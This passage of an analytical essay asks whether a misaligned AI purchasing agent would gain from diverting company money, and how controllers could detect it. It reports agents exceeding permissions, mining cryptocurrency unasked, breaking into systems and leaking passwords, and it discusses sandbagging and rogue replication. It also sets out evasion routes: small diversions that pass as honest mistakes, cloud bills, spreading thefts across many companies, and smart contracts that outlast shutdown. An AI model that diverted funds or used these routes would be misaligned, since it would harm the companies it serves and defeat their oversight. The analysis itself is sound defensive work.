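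Suppose the example company's agent makes honest mistakes on 2% of its payments, or 400 a year, and also diverts $500,000 in 200 payments of $2,500. A reviewer who checks a random sample of 400 payments and recognises every bad one would find 12 on average. Without the diversion she would find eight on average, but she would still find 12 or more by chance about one time in nine, so she cannot conclude much from the number alone.

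She can learn more from who received the payments. Honest mistakes would normally involve many suppliers, and some of the mistakes would favour the company. If four of the 12 bad payments went to one small supplier, she should look at everything that supplier received. Unusual activity is easiest to see where there is little other activity. OpenAI's agents left roughly 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Two hundred payments to a previously unused supplier would similarly stand out in the supplier totals.

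A repeated pattern does not prove intent, however. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) tested AI agents on building financial spreadsheets and traced 44% of the faulty results to misread instructions. In some cases, agents paid employees a full month's salary twice a month. In a real payroll, that mistake would benefit the same people every month. Misread instructions and poor professional judgment together caused 85% of the faulty results among the stronger agents and 52% among the weaker ones, which made many more technical errors. As agents improve, more of their remaining mistakes may look like reasonable decisions, which would make them harder for a reviewer to distinguish from deliberate errors.

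Honest mistakes can also prolong a diversion, because reviewers may take it for another mistake. A clerk who finds a $2,500 payment for missing supplies may recover the money, note a software error and move on, but the agent may do the same thing again. An AI coding assistant exposed company passwords in ten sessions over three weeks, according to TechRadar's *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, which relies on a security company's observations. The clerk should therefore record who received each mistaken payment. If a supplier appears on that list repeatedly, the controller should suspend the agent's payments to it until someone outside the purchasing system has confirmed what the supplier delivered.

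## Whether sums of that size would matter to a misaligned AI

A *misaligned AI* is one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. If the example company's purchasing agent were misaligned, it might divert between $20,000 and $7 million before someone stopped it. The company would want that money back, but it is less clear that the money would help the agent much.

The argument that it would has five premises:

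1. Money serves almost any aim.
2. A sum of this size buys something that changes the system's prospects.
3. The system can spend the money without anyone tracing it.
4. Taking money works better than earning it or using computing power directly.
5. Discovery comes too late to reverse what the money has done.

The argument holds only if all five are true. If each had an 80% chance of being true, given the ones above it, the argument would have a 33% chance of holding. At 50% each, the chance would be 3%.

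### Money as a means to other aims

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would tend to acquire resources, because resources help with nearly any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). An AI that tries to prove theorems and one that tries to make paperclips could both use more computers. A company therefore can't assume that an agent whose job is to buy stationery has no use for money.

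Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, apply this reasoning to agents that can hold cryptocurrency. They see a risk that such agents will often treat cryptocurrency as a shortcut, because it can pay for goods, services and human helpers.

The argument applies better to a system that plans far ahead than to most purchasing software. An agent that orders printer paper and then ends its session can't spend its savings later. Theft is also risky, since an agent caught stealing would probably lose its access to everything else.

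Still, a short task can create a need for money. The OpenAI research model that spent another wallet's test tokens did so to pay a fee and finish its work. Such a need ends with the task, so it better explains why an AI would occasionally divert a small sum than why it would steadily accumulate money.

The closest documented case of an AI system seeking money unasked comes from Alibaba. According to Marino and Juels, researchers there found that, without instruction, an agent they were developing had set out to mine cryptocurrency, which means doing computing work in return for coins. One case does not show how common such behaviour is, or whether the agent would have used the coins.

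Of the recent incidents described here, only the one with the test tokens clearly involved getting hold of funds. In the others, agents mostly sought something else. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, concluded that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were mainly trying to find out how their test was scored. Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code* reports that agents in the UK AI Security Institute's cyber security test that month took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an incident in which agents tried to exploit weaknesses in the research group's own website during an outside evaluation.

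The Institute (AISI) also looked for agents that try to copy themselves without being told to, which would be a stronger sign of long-term aims. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found no evidence of this. The premise is therefore convincing in theory, but the evidence so far is mostly about agents that exceed their permissions to complete a task, and there is very little evidence of agents that save up.

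### What the money would buy

An AI system would most obviously buy computing power. Developers train and run large models on specialised chips called GPUs, which cloud companies rent out by the hour. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives median prices for November 2026 of $3.92 an hour for an H100, a widely used GPU, or $3.26 if reserved in advance. The table uses a round $3, which slightly overstates how much computing time the agent could buy.

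It also shows how long the money would keep one copy of GLM-5.3, a large model that anyone can download, running. Spheron, a cloud company, says the model fits on eight H200s, which have more memory than H100s. On 27 November 2026, Spheron charged $38.96 an hour for eight H200s, or about $341,000 a year.

| Sum | GPU-hours at $3 | GPUs for a year | Time it runs one copy of GLM-5.3 | Share of $500 million |
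|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 17,000 | 2 | 53 days | 0.01% |
| $500,000 | 167,000 | 19 | 1.5 years | 0.1% |
| $8 million | 2.7 million | 304 | 23 years | 1.6% |

The last column compares each sum with the cost of training a leading model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs for the models it released. That was a tenth of its spending on research computing, most of which went on experiments and other preparation. An agent with $8 million could not build a competitor to the leading models.

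Comparing amounts of computation gives a similar answer. The largest training run of known size, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to Epoch AI. If each rented GPU sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second (a reasonable assumption for an H100), 2.7 million GPU-hours would provide about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, less than 1% of Grok 4's total.

The gap will probably widen. According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive training run now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 did in 2023. In 2024, Epoch AI projected that the largest runs would pass $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued.

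But the agent could run an existing model instead of training one. One copy of GLM-5.3 can work on several tasks at once. NVIDIA's technical guide *GLM-5.3/5.2* describes a test in which three copies on 24 H200s handled 32 requests at the same time, or about 11 per copy. At that rate, $500,000 would pay for about 16 tasks running around the clock for a year, and $8 million would pay for about 250.

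A sum of $50,000 would run a smaller model for longer. DeepSeek V4 Flash needs only two H200s, according to Yotta Labs (2026). At Sarı's median price of $4.61 an hour for each H200, $50,000 would pay for about seven and a half months.

Whether this changes the system's prospects depends partly on who controls its model. Suppose the purchasing agent's model is kept on its developer's servers. The agent can rent GPUs, but it can't run itself on them without first stealing its own *weights*, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. It could run GLM-5.3 instead, but that model was trained differently and may not share the agent's aims.

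The agent could still tell GLM-5.3 what to do, which weakens this objection somewhat. The objection is weaker still if the agent is itself an open model, because its weights can then be downloaded. In either case, the money would buy a small workforce that nobody supervises.

That workforce would be tiny by industry standards. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports an estimate that the memory in AI chips shipped through 2027 could run at least 33 million agents at once using leading models. The 250 tasks that $8 million pays for are less than a hundred-thousandth of that number. A group of 250 unsupervised agents might do real local harm, for example by defrauding people, but it would hardly shift the balance of power between AI systems and humans.

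A fixed sum will buy more capability each year because better models and chips do more work per hour, even though GPUs are not getting cheaper to rent. The median hourly price for the newest group in Sarı's index rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. Yet according to Epoch AI, the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Even at the slowest of these rates, work that costs $500,000 this year would cost about $56,000 next year. But the company's own security software will also become cheaper to run.

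### Whether anyone could trace it

A bank transfer from the example company leaves a record of who received the money. Banks also have to identify their customers, which is a serious obstacle for software with no legal identity. AISI's *RepliBench*, a set of 20 tests published in 2025, measures the skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet. The models tested failed completely at the test that imitated a bank's identity check. AISI expected them to improve quickly, so a controller can't count on this obstacle lasting.

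Cryptocurrency weakens some of these protections. Marino and Juels point out that the accounts are not tied to real names and that payments generally can't be stopped or reversed. But the amounts and account addresses are usually public, and the exchanges where people swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money can often identify customers, though Marino and Juels add that these controls have gaps. The example company's agent has access to bank payments and cards but no cryptocurrency, so it would first have to get some from an exchange or another supplier, which the company can refuse to approve.

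The better reply to this objection is that computing power is an ordinary purchase. If the agent is allowed to buy cloud services, a bill from a well-known provider would not look suspicious, and the provider would have delivered what it charged for. But the payment would be easy to trace once someone asked which project had used the servers. A controller can remove much of this risk by having the engineering department, rather than the agent, match each cloud bill to a project.

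The premise is therefore doubtful if it means that nobody *could* trace the money, but more plausible if it means only that nobody would try for a while, which is also how most human frauds survive.

### Earning money, or taking computing power directly

An AI system that wanted $500,000 might try to earn it. Earned money attracts less attention than stolen money, and the system could keep it after someone examined the accounts. Marino and Juels describe an agent called Terminal of Truths whose wallet held a novelty cryptocurrency. The agent promoted the currency and raised the value of its holding to more than $1 million, which exceeds the middle estimate of $700,000 for the purchasing agent's diversions. But Terminal of Truths benefited from being new, and imitators would have less of that advantage.

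Ordinary paid work seems harder. In November 2026, Epoch AI published a test of six models, including the top two on its capability index, on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it sets for employees. Honest agents have also lost money in business simulations, though these are only a rough guide to how much a model could earn, because their designers supply the customers. In AISI's replication tests, models had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money, but real people might be less willing.

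If AI systems are bad at earning money, an agent that already has permission to spend some has more reason to steal it. But the money would also be less useful to it, because a model that can't do an employee's work gains less from renting servers to run more copies of itself. Models good enough to make those servers valuable will also be better at earning money honestly. Theft is most attractive between these two cases, when copies are useful but nobody will pay for their work, perhaps because they have no bank account or legal identity.

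Some systems could take computing power instead of money, since an agent that works inside an AI company runs close to a large supply of GPUs. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, or about $4.5 million an hour. At that rate, $8 million, the purchasing auditor's materiality threshold, pays for less than two hours. An agent that secretly used one-thousandth of the company's computing power for a year would obtain about $40 million worth, five times that threshold.

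METR examined this possibility with the cooperation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small *rogue deployments*, which it defines as sets of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR had unusually good access, including to the models' unedited reasoning. The companies could remove information from the report or withdraw without explanation, but METR stands by its conclusions.

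For an agent inside an AI company, then, diverting money looks like a poor substitute for using the company's computers. The example company's purchasing agent has no access to such computers, so diverting money may well be its best option. Small diversions are therefore the most likely route for the systems that can do the least with the money.

### What would survive discovery

The speed of detection matters less than it seems, because a diversion discovered after 17 months may still be easy to undo. At the middle estimate of $42,000 a month, the agent could afford to run about one and a half copies of GLM-5.3. If it spent the money as it came in, the cloud provider would shut the copies down soon after the company stopped the payments. If it saved the money, a bank or exchange might freeze the account.

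To survive discovery, the system would need copies that could earn enough to cover their own costs and keep running after people started looking for them. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR considered whether AI agents could spread this way and found no decisive barrier in principle. This early analysis concerned what future agents might do and did not establish whether any existing model had the necessary skills.

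AISI's tests divide replication into four steps: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing a copy on new computers, and keeping access to those computers. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 tests. By summer 2025, two models had exceeded 60%, according to AISI.

The models did best at obtaining money and computing power and worse at installing copies and keeping access. This is a problem for the argument about small diversions, because stolen money would help a model with the step it already handles best. Staying online once its hosting provider wanted to remove it would be harder. Money can still help indirectly, since a system with more of it can afford more failed attempts.

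*Replication* can also mean something less demanding. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) tested the whole task and claimed that existing systems could already do it. AISI was more cautious because its tests are simplified. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate in reality or would try to. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because making one working copy is much easier than keeping it running for months against the wishes of the computer's owner.

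In early 2026, METR judged that the agents it studied could start rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust against security and monitoring, which also makes the premise doubtful for those agents. But METR expected this to change substantially within months, and developers have since released stronger models, so its judgment is not much reassurance about the agents companies are using now.

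Purchases that need no further payments are harder to undo. Marino and Juels give the example of a *smart contract*, a program on a blockchain that can hold and send money. Once it is running, usually nobody can alter or delete it, even its creator. If an agent used one to run a fraudulent investment scheme, the scheme could keep attracting victims after the agent had been switched off. A small sum spent this way before discovery could therefore do disproportionate harm.

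### Many agents that each take a little

A misaligned model might also run at many companies at once. If a thousand agents based on the same model each diverted $50,000 a year from a different company, they would take $50 million in total, but each company would lose only a small fraction of its auditor's materiality threshold. More companies may soon be exposed, because AISI found that new tools for financial agents increasingly let them carry out transactions rather than only read data. But a thousand diversions are harder to keep secret. Even if each company had only a 1% chance of discovering its own in a given month, the chance of at least one discovery in the first month would be more than 99.99%, assuming discoveries are independent. To make use of the total, the agents would also have to send the money to related recipients, which banks might notice. One company's discovery would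 protect the others only if it warned the model's developer, which it may not do if it treats the first month's loss of about $4,000 as a software error.

### A small diversion as a warning

Even if $40,000 would be of no use to a misaligned AI, the company should want to know whether its agent took the money deliberately. SEC staff treat a manager's intent as possible evidence that a small misstatement matters. The company would learn more from an agent's intent than from a clerk's, because a deliberate diversion by one agent is evidence about every copy of the same model. Some of those copies may have authority over far more than a purchasing budget.

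The strength of that evidence depends little on the amount. Marino and Juels describe an agent that was supposed to send someone a $100 tip but sent $450,000 by mistake. Another sent $100,000 to an attacker who had manipulated it. Neither loss shows that the agent had aims of its own. The Alibaba agent's attempt to mine cryptocurrency is much better evidence of misalignment, whether or not it succeeded.

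Suppose the example company's controller initially thinks there is a 1% chance that the agent is diverting money on purpose. She then finds a $2,500 payment for supplies that never arrived. Honest agents make such mistakes too, so she judges the payment only one and a half times as likely from a dishonest agent as from an honest one, and her estimate rises to about 1.5%. If she instead finds a dozen such payments to one previously unused supplier, and judges this pattern a hundred times as likely from a dishonest agent, her estimate rises to about 50%. Both estimates would be the same if each payment had been for $25.

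The figure of "a hundred times" is uncertain because a misread instruction can produce the same pattern. If the pattern is only ten times as likely with a deliberate diversion as without one, the chance of diversion is 9% rather than 50%.

AISI had a similar problem when it tested ways to detect *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs badly on a test. AISI reported that its methods became less accurate when a larger model did a complex task with outside tools, possibly because models make more honest mistakes on hard tasks and monitors sometimes struggle to tell these from deliberate ones. An automated search of more than 2,700 records of earlier tests found no model that reasoned openly about underperforming, but AISI acknowledged that models might be doing so in ways its monitors could not detect.

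A company can test a software agent in a way that it can't test a clerk, by giving it the same orders again with the supplier's name changed and seeing whether the mistakes continue. If the agent makes them for any supplier, they are more likely to be accidental. If only the original supplier benefits, the controller has a much stronger reason to suspect that the agent diverted the money deliberately or that an outsider manipulated the agent.

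A clean result would be less conclusive, because AISI found a few cases in which models noticed they were being tested and behaved differently. The controller may never be sure what happened, but even a 9% chance of a deliberate diversion would justify suspending the agent's authority to pay while someone investigates, since employees could handle its 80 or so payments a day.
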